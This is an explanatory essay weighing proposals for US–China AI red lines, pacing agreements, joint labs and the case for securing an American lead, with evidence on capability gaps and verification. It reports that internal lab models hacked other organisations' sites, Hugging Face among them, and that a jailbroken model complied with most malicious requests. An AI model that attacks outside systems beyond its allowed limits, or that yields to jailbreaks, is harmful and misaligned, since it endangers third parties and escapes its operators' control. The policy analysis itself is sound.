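# Should US and Chinese AI Labs Agree on Red Lines Before Competing?

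## The two questions and the labs involved

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. Some researchers and policy analysts argue that, before this competition goes much further, the two sides should agree on things that neither will build or do. Such a limit is called a red line, which a developer or a state commits not to cross, whatever its rivals do within the agreed limits. Most of the proposals respond to fears of crippling cyberattacks, of models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

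Others answer that the United States has to secure its lead first, or that the two countries can manage only modest talks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, so the disagreement now has practical relevance to those talks.

The first question in this dispute is whether US–China competition in AI is an arms race, and the second is whether red lines should come before competition. The positions people hold do not fit the common assumption that answering the first settles the second. On that assumption, nobody can accept limits if there is a race, and cooperation should be easy if there is none.

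### Race and restraint

Scholars of international relations generally use the term "arms race" for a competitive build-up of military power between rival states, in which each side arms in response to what the other has or seems about to have. Two countries that modernise their armies at the same time for unrelated reasons are therefore not in an arms race. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Arms-race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses, although the scholarly definition does not require a winner.

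AI fits the definition awkwardly. Private companies build most of it, mainly to sell, and the same model that writes one firm's software can look for security flaws in another's. Whether the term applies depends largely on whether Washington and Beijing are each pushing their labs forward in response to the other.

Trump has no doubt that AI is a contest to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent's refusal depends on a prediction about China, so evidence that China was willing to pause could in principle change it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the same point, but adds that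 the American position might stay the same whatever Beijing did.

The Center, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, agrees with the administration that there is a race, and sees a race among the labs within each country as well as one between the countries. It still wants both governments to discuss pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Its argument relies on China's self-interest rather than on trust. A rogue AI that spread chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the Center's analysts think the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about its own labs.

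Rendall and colleagues also want cooperation, but they doubt that China is racing. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little public evidence that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They fear that American talk of a race could start one, so their doubt is part of their case for restraint. The Center for American Progress makes a similar recommendation but starts from the view that China is racing.

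Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is harder to classify. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he wanted the United States to win at every layer of the industry, from energy and chips up to applications, and called a comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons "lunacy". Three months later, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he dismissed the idea that AI will end humanity as "complete nonsense". Huang comes closest to the view that there is no arms race and no reason to slow down, yet in the interview with Patel he also urged American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and thought it essential that both sides try to agree on what not to use AI for. He also has a commercial stake, and was defending the sale of Nvidia's chips to China in the same interview.

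Anthropic holds two views that many people consider opposed. In a policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that America and its allies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It has also said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, as soon as possible. These views are compatible if a lead makes a slowdown feasible, but they conflict if the measures that protect the lead also make China unwilling to negotiate.

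### What "before competing" can mean

The competition began years ago, so the labs can't literally agree on red lines before it. "Before" has at least three workable meanings, and each would require very different things of the labs.

On the most demanding reading, work at the frontier stops until the parties reach an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People would keep the safe applications they already have, so companies could presumably still compete to sell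 those. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the plan depends heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other keeps the agreement. The side that is ahead would also give up the most by signing, which helps explain why Washington finds this version the least attractive.

Labs can also agree on red lines while they compete, building as fast as they like but treating certain acts as off limits. Huang's proposal is a narrow version of this, because it restricts what people do with AI but not what labs may train. A limit on training or release would constrain the labs more. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends something looser in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He wants each country to reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and treats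 a binding agreement as a bonus. This is not strictly a joint red line, since neither side promises the other anything.

The remaining possibility is a conditional promise, in which neither side changes anything today but both commit to slow down if a specified danger appears. The Center for American Progress asked the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to pace development. It took the phrase from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that distinguished such threats from mere technological competition. Many observers read the post as a statement of Beijing's conditions for talks. The Center would start with a narrow definition and widen it later.

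A promise of this sort is easy to make but harder to apply at the threshold, because a lab or government that is ahead, or about to be, has a strong incentive to say that the danger has not arrived. The two sides may also define the danger differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese use many different definitions of "loss of control". The Center also concedes that frontier models may already have outstripped people's ability to understand and control them, in which case a future trigger would come too late.

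These differences matter when reading statements for or against red lines. When Bessent ruled out a pause, for example, he rejected the precondition but left room for the weaker versions. A few days earlier, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, he had previewed an agenda that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Reuters reported that Washington had also floated asking American and Chinese labs to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

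### The labs and how each government supervises them

The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their best models are closed, so customers use them through the company's service and never receive the trained parameters, or weights. Meta is another large developer, and Amazon has the strongest American open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The main Chinese labs include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, and the Chinese government has made openness central to its AI strategy. Open weights affect which red lines are practical, because a developer cannot recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards.

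An agreement could bind the labs directly or bind their governments. If only some labs sign, they risk falling behind domestic competitors that did not. A government can bind all of its labs, but only to the extent that it can supervise them.

China's supervision is more developed than that of the United States. Sheehan writes that over four years its regulators have produced the world's most extensive and detailed rules on AI, built around mandatory registration and testing of models. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The first rules dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online, because the state wanted to protect its existing information controls. Later rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and safeguards are beginning to appear for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Sheehan judges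 that none of this slowed innovation dramatically. The system gives Beijing a working means of influencing its labs, but its regulators have mostly tested for forbidden speech, which does not necessarily prepare them to test for a model that evades its operators. Research on frontier safety is also newer in China than in the United States.

The American arrangement dates from an executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. As of September the government had not published the framework, and litigants had gone to court to obtain it. The Center for American Progress, which has also demanded publication, describes the result as a secret, de facto licensing system. The government has acted as though it had licensing powers. It took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks by applying export controls, which it otherwise uses mainly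 to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so those models face fewer restrictions inside the United States than American ones do.

Beijing has made US oversight of its own labs part of the negotiations. The CCTV post argued that before Washington asks China to restrict releases and disclose risks, it should investigate American companies and submit them to outside audits. The Center replied that the United States had mostly met this demand already. It cited an Illinois law that requires independent audits and the state attorneys general who are investigating OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That reply seems generous, because the audits don't begin until January 2028 and the Center could not say whether the federal government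 was investigating the hack. Americans are also suing to read the framework, so foreign officials can hardly assess it.

### How far the Chinese models trail

Among publicly available models, the best Chinese ones were roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones at the end of 2026, depending largely on how the gap is measured.

The shortest estimate comes from the Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale and is published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a closed model had first matched the score of the leading open-weight model. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now had 368. Raschka counted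 only open-weight models, so a closed Chinese model could in principle be closer.

The lag is somewhat longer in hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the models try to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well on three new ranges as an Anthropic model from June 2026, about five months after the Anthropic model appeared. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it thinks the July estimate has broadly held. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

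Gaps in points are harder to interpret. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. By contrast, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

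Much of that apparent collapse probably reflects a change in the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 at its October launch, three points below the leader. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index to put more weight on unpublished questions and on complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. According to Huxiu, new releases in a little over a month widened the gap from 12 points to 18. So about six points of the widening since October seem real, and the new scoring probably accounts for most of the other nine. The revision may still have exposed a real weakness, since Huxiu describes Chinese models as poorer at scientific research and software engineering.

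All of these figures compare released models, and labs may have stronger ones in private. The figures also reflect American labs going at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate the capability China produces with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it draws from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The larger the American-derived share, the more an American slowdown would slow China as well.

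## The case for agreeing on red lines first

Supporters of early limits disagree about how much to limit, but most of them rely on some version of one argument:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would cross borders, whichever country's lab caused them.
2. Competition discourages restraint by one side alone, because a lab or country that slows down expects its rivals to use the time to overtake it.
3. A limit that binds both sides costs neither of them its position relative to the other.
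4. Limits are easier to agree before a dangerous capability exists than after one side has it.

They conclude that the two countries should settle some shared limits now and compete over everything else.

Few people in the debate deny that the harms could cross borders. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and such attacks need not stay within one country. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) worry that as the United States and China advance, other groups will find it easier to copy their systems, and that one of those groups might use a model to design and release a new pathogen. Brundage and Werner also note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties and set up hotlines in the same decades that they competed for nuclear dominance and for sales of nuclear power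 technology to developing countries.

There is good evidence that competition discourages restraint. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice.

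Companies do sometimes hold back unilaterally, though. After the July hacks, both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Companies seem able to pause briefly despite competition when the cause is obvious, but we have no example of a long pause.

The claim that a joint limit preserves relative positions is weaker, and depends on the limit. If both sides promise to keep their models from attacking outside systems, neither gives up much. If both stop training on the same day, the leader keeps its lead but loses the chance to extend it. A shared cap on capability is worse for the leader, because the other side can keep improving until it reaches the cap. With Chinese models three to seven months behind, a cap at today's American level could erase the lead within a year. Joint limits can also deprive both sides of the benefits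 of better AI, even when the ranking stays the same.

One argument for agreeing early is that a government has nothing to surrender when it renounces a capability it does not yet have. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that there was limited time for a deal before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI. But the events of 2026 partly suggest the opposite. The Center for American Progress credits the shock of the July hacks, which happened because the capability already existed, with making leaders on both sides more willing to talk. Agreement probably gets easier as a danger becomes visible, but harder as one side begins to profit from the capability. To get around this, several of the proposals would have the two sides agree now on limits that would apply later.

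### Huang's dialogue on misuse

Huang asks for less than anyone else. He wants researchers on both sides to talk, and the two countries to try to agree on what not to use AI for. His proposal follows from his view of China's strength. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China has plenty of computing power. He also said that China makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers. If he is right, the United States cannot stop China from building a model that hacks as well as Mythos, and can only try to persuade it not to use one for attacks. When Patel asked how such a model was not a weapon, Huang first called for dialogue with researchers, with China and with every other country, and then said that the United States should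 stay ahead.

He did not name specific uses to rule out or say whether researchers or governments would make the promise. Governments would presumably have to make it, since researchers cannot commit their countries' intelligence services. The limit would apply as soon as the parties agreed to it, without waiting for a trigger.

Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, which is a good reason to check his facts, including his estimates of China's computing power. But an agreement on misuse could be worth having whether or not Nvidia sells chips there, so his interest doesn't justify rejecting the proposal. Some people who disagree with Huang about chips also want coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports export controls and has called for a way to pace development. Brundage and Werner believe the controls have slowed China's progress, but they still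 expect China to have very powerful AI eventually and want an agreement in place by then.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers it naive to rely on a promise not to misuse AI. He thinks China has a long history of breaking such promises, and Huang offered no way to verify this one. Even a government that meant to keep its word would at least have to restrict and monitor users' requests to its models. Mowshowitz thinks it would be much easier not to develop the capability.

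Open-weight models strengthen Mowshowitz's point, since a developer cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. Still, it seems too strong to call an unenforced promise worthless. Both governments have their own reasons to keep criminals from using AI to attack banks or power grids, and a shared list of forbidden uses would at least establish what counts as a breach. Where a government could gain by cheating in secret, as in espionage, Mowshowitz is probably right that the promise would mean little without enforcement. But he objects only to limits on use. He supports talks with China and agreement on things not to do, and the difficulty of enforcing limits on use is a reason to prefer limits on what labs build.

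### The employees' letter and the labs' replies

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to pace that automation.

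The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it did not specify which countries would take part, what they would limit or what would trigger the limit. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint made so many signatures possible, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on when to start one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that might wipe out humanity.

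The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They were still a small minority of staff, making up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, according to a rough count on 28 July that used workforce sizes from LinkedIn. None of the prominent signatories Mowshowitz lists is from Moonshot, DeepSeek or the other main Chinese labs. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that a pacing mechanism could begin with just the United States and China, and that other countries would follow them.

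OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. OpenAI's role in the wording makes the letter better evidence of what its leadership was willing to support, but somewhat weaker evidence of independent alarm among its staff.

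Anthropic had already made a more specific offer in June. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). It wanted several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). This offer depends on what other labs do, whereas most conditional proposals would take effect only if a particular danger appeared. Anthropic left unclear whether a Chinese lab several months behind counts as near the frontier, though the multiple-country condition would be hard to meet without one.

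OpenAI followed a week later with a call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September Pachocki went further than his company. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that labs would commonly slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety standards that a lab must meet before it continues development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards.

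Pachocki also said that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. A pacing agreement would have to allow training for defense, or its supporters would have to explain why defenders could wait for more powerful models.

So far the labs have given up little by making these statements. The statements depend on a means of verification that does not yet exist, so a lab can sincerely endorse pacing and keep training at full speed.

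### Agreements between the two governments

The Center for American Progress wrote its proposals for a US–China dialogue that it expected in September 2026. The American side would open with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and take questions from the Chinese. The two governments would then work towards five deliverables:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
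- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to slow frontier development;
- a working group on pacing, with officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations from both countries, and a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and on controlling models;
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI.

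Only the definition would create a red line. The working group might produce others, because the Center wanted it to examine a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

The declaration on research is more contentious than it looks. The Center's analysts argue that better alignment and control techniques give no country or company a long-term advantage. They would consider publishing some American work even if China published nothing, because Chinese labs might build it into open-weight models that people everywhere use. But Pachocki says progress in alignment is closely tied to general progress in AI. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers and was also key to making the first AI assistants. A lab that published the next discovery of this kind could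 help its competitors build a better product, so the two governments would probably have to argue over what counts as safety research.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a more definite trigger in January 2026, in a note for the research group Forethought that he does not plan to develop further. The trigger would be the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had begun, guided by benchmarks of AI performance, investment and the wider economy. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights in the meantime.

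The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, and less familiar problems such as who may claim resources in space and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that no country has become far more powerful than the rest, and late enough that political leaders can see what is coming. China would not have to sign anything beforehand and could decide whether to join when the threshold was reached. This makes the plan easier to begin but gives Washington no assurance that China would pause.

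A month is short enough that, on current estimates, the United States would keep its lead. MacAskill accepts that rivals could use the time to try to steal weights, and that the convention would come too late if the explosion took only days or weeks. He is less convincing on what happens afterwards. Critics could say the treaties would lack force because the United States would soon hold all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to comply, or that the delegates could negotiate guarantees, such as a requirement to develop later AI through an international collaboration. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on American goodwill, so their trust in the treaties would depend almost entirely on those guarantees.

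A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post called for Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty. It would forbid unsafe AI but affect development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats, such as loss of control. A global network of AI safety institutes, with China as a new member, would judge whether a model was safe, and control over computing power would force developers to cooperate. According to the article, neither country would have to regulate alone and risk giving the other an advantage, and nobody would have to predict when the dangers will arrive. The treaty would go well beyond the Center's deliverables because it would be binding and someone other than the two governments' negotiators would decide when it applied. Both countries would still have to accept unwelcome verdicts from institutes that are often government bodies.

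### Sharing the frontier, or closing it

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also want to end the race, but they think disarmament would sacrifice too much. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they therefore propose that the two countries share the technology. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and neither side could gain a decisive military advantage from the best model if both had it.

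A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib instead propose merging a leading lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and funding the joint lab heavily enough to keep it ahead of all others. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for the United States and China. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI models roughly equally, since a shared model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. The plan includes no trigger and no forbidden capability. Goldstein and Salib expect the joint lab to take more care over safety because it would not be afraid of falling behind.

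The plan would fail if either government secretly built something better, so it reduces the problem of trust without removing it. The United States, which has far more computing power, would also give up much more under the equal split.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, keeps the existing companies and puts them all under joint supervision. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project wants all major powers to eventually join a deal centred on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

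In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. An American president proposes it in the late 2020s after a series of alarming models. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that is always in force and that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend roughly ten years using those systems to work on alignment.

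Alexander also explains why the authors don't want to wait longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The authors also assume that each side would hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models anyway.

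Some critics think Plan A allows too much. One commenter on the announcement argued that controls on data centres would not stop researchers from discovering an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that the scenario also includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement leaves less room for such a discovery because it would also ban dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would also set thresholds for the size of training runs, above which signatories must accept monitoring or stop altogether. Inspectors would only have to measure the size of a run, so the parties could not escape the thresholds by denying that a model was dangerous.

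Plan A predicts that China would agree because it shares American fears about AI and is currently losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The same tie would require the United States to give up its lead. Friedman criticizes the plan on this point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds or who inspects facilities with links to the military. He also objects that Plan A simply assumes the political change in Washington on which it depends.

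The paper openly assumes that, in its scenario, America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it normally would. It therefore gives reasons why Beijing might accept a deal, but does not show that an American president would offer one. That would depend largely on how much safety the president thought the American lead could provide without China's help.

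## The case for securing the lead first

Many people who want the United States to secure its lead before accepting limits also believe that AI is dangerous. They disagree with supporters of early red lines mainly about which should come first. They think a lead makes the world safer whether or not China ever signs anything, while under a premature agreement the United States could lose its lead and get nothing in return. They expect the leading country to have time for safety work and for repairing vulnerable software. They also fear what an authoritarian state would do with the strongest AI, and they doubt that China would keep an agreement.

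### Spending part of the lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in June 2024. He recommended that the United States compete fiercely, partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right, as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He expected the country to need that extra time during an intelligence explosion. A country a year ahead, for instance, unlike one level with its rival, could move its researchers and chips to alignment for several months and still finish first. Under his plan, Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

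In February 2025, Dario Amodei said on Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk podcast that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend about six months of that lead on safety. He favoured export controls because they would keep the country ahead without requiring its labs to speed up.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race is harmful in itself. When Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. An early formal model of AI races supports this argument. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs would be as careful if they were ahead. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak (a technique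 for getting around a model's safeguards), it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with these labs and chose the evidence, and the models are now old.

The main reply is that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want to do this. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

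The lead would also be hard to use in practice, because no single lab owns it. A lab that paused for six months would probably fall behind an American rival before a Chinese one caught up. Someone would have to coordinate the American labs, and nobody does so now. The reply therefore succeeds against current American policy, but not against a government that had committed in advance to using the lead to pause and could make its labs comply.

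The present lead of three to seven months would not provide much time either. In Amodei's example, the leader uses a quarter of its lead, which would be roughly three to eight weeks. That might be enough to improve safeguards after an incident, but it is very unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

China could also copy or steal the leader's advances while the leader worked on safety. Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. These methods have so far shortened the lead without eliminating it. Stealing a finished model's weights would be more serious, because the thief would match that model at once. The risk of copying and theft weakens the case for securing the lead first, which depends on good security at the labs.

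Another gap in Aschenbrenner's plan is that he seemed to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Rendall and colleagues find a preventive war between two nuclear powers hard to imagine, but they don't rule it out. The risk of such a war is mostly an objection to plans for a decisive and permanent victory, because a government has much less reason to go to war over a rival's lead of a few months.

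### Repairing software before rivals can attack it

In his April 2026 interview with Huang, Patel argued that an American lead gives defenders a head start, though he said he was playing devil's advocate and did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system designed to be especially secure. Because Anthropic built the model first, it could hold it back for a month or so and give American companies access so they could repair their software. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have been the first to use it, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

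Patel also argued that the number of copies of a model a country can run matters. A million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, so a country short of chips is less of a threat even if its model is equally good.

Huang answered that China already had plenty of computing power, and that the head start would work only if China had none. This doesn't answer Patel's argument, which depends only on China arriving later. When Patel said that arriving early would allow Americans to prepare, Huang asked why the chip industry should lose an entire market to benefit the companies that make models.

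Events since then support Patel. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Defenders also had about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's later model, Mythos 5. But that head start gives less protection than it seems to, because a fix protects people only after they install it, and hospitals and factories often run old software for years. Defenders would also need a new head start whenever a better model appeared.

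This is the best-supported argument for securing the lead, but it counts against only some agreements. If both countries promised not to let their models attack outside systems, American companies could still find and fix flaws as before. A shared cap on capability would hinder that work if, as Pachocki argued, defenders will need more powerful models.

The head start also does not protect anyone from a lab's own mistakes. The models that hacked other organisations' sites in July 2026 were American, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them.

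Beijing also has reason to see this head start as a threat, since a company that can find flaws to repair them could also exploit them. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic presents the remark as a sign of how far ahead the United States is, but it also suggests that an American lead could push China to race harder.

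### The strongest AI in authoritarian hands

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Anthropic explains that dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited what they can do, and that powerful AI could remove this limit by doing the work instead. The Chinese authorities already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang, and China exports such technology to other autocratic governments. China's military is also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks that a regime with the most capable models could field a new military capability within weeks.

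The argument combines fears about repression inside China and Chinese power abroad, and an American lead helps much more with the second. A government doesn't need the best model to read messages or recognise faces. The surveillance in Xinjiang relied on systems far weaker than today's, and a Chinese model two years behind the frontier in 2028 would still be better than anything available now. An American lead could delay the automation of repression in China but would not prevent it. In a military or cyber conflict, however, the two sides' relative abilities matter a great deal.

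Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. If AI lets rulers do without human enforcers in China, it could do the same in the United States, and a president with no serious foreign rival would have one less reason for restraint. This refutes the claim that an American lead is enough to protect freedom, but it doesn't show that it makes no difference who leads. The United States has elections, independent courts and several competing labs, any of which might stop an abuse of power, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable checks. There is therefore still a case for securing the lead, but anyone who makes it also needs to explain what would limit the American government's own use of AI.

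### Whether China would keep an agreement

Bessent expects China to refuse a pause, while others, such as Mowshowitz, expect it to make promises and then break them. Even the Center for American Progress, which favours talks, says Beijing has a long record of appropriating foreign companies' intellectual property. Rendall and colleagues, who also favour cooperation, accept that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. An agreement nobody could verify would probably constrain the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would help expose a breach at home.

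A lead would be useful insurance against cheating, although inspection would deal with cheating more directly. If the United States were 18 months ahead when China broke an agreement, it would have many months to notice and respond. If the two were level, China might gain a serious advantage before anyone detected the breach. This is a good reason to want a lead while an agreement is in force, especially while inspection is new and unreliable. It is a weaker reason to delay negotiations, since the two sides could design the inspections while the United States was still ahead.

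Another version of the argument is that China would sign only if it were behind. Plan A likewise expects Beijing to accept a tie because it is losing. Anthropic similarly writes that the prospects for productive engagement are best when the United States has a large advantage.

But China is already behind. If that makes it willing to sign, the United States should make an offer now, particularly if it fears that its lead will shrink. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions fit the idea that the trailing side wants limits and the leading side does not. Xi may only want to slow the Americans down, but Washington can't find out what he would accept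 without proposing something specific.

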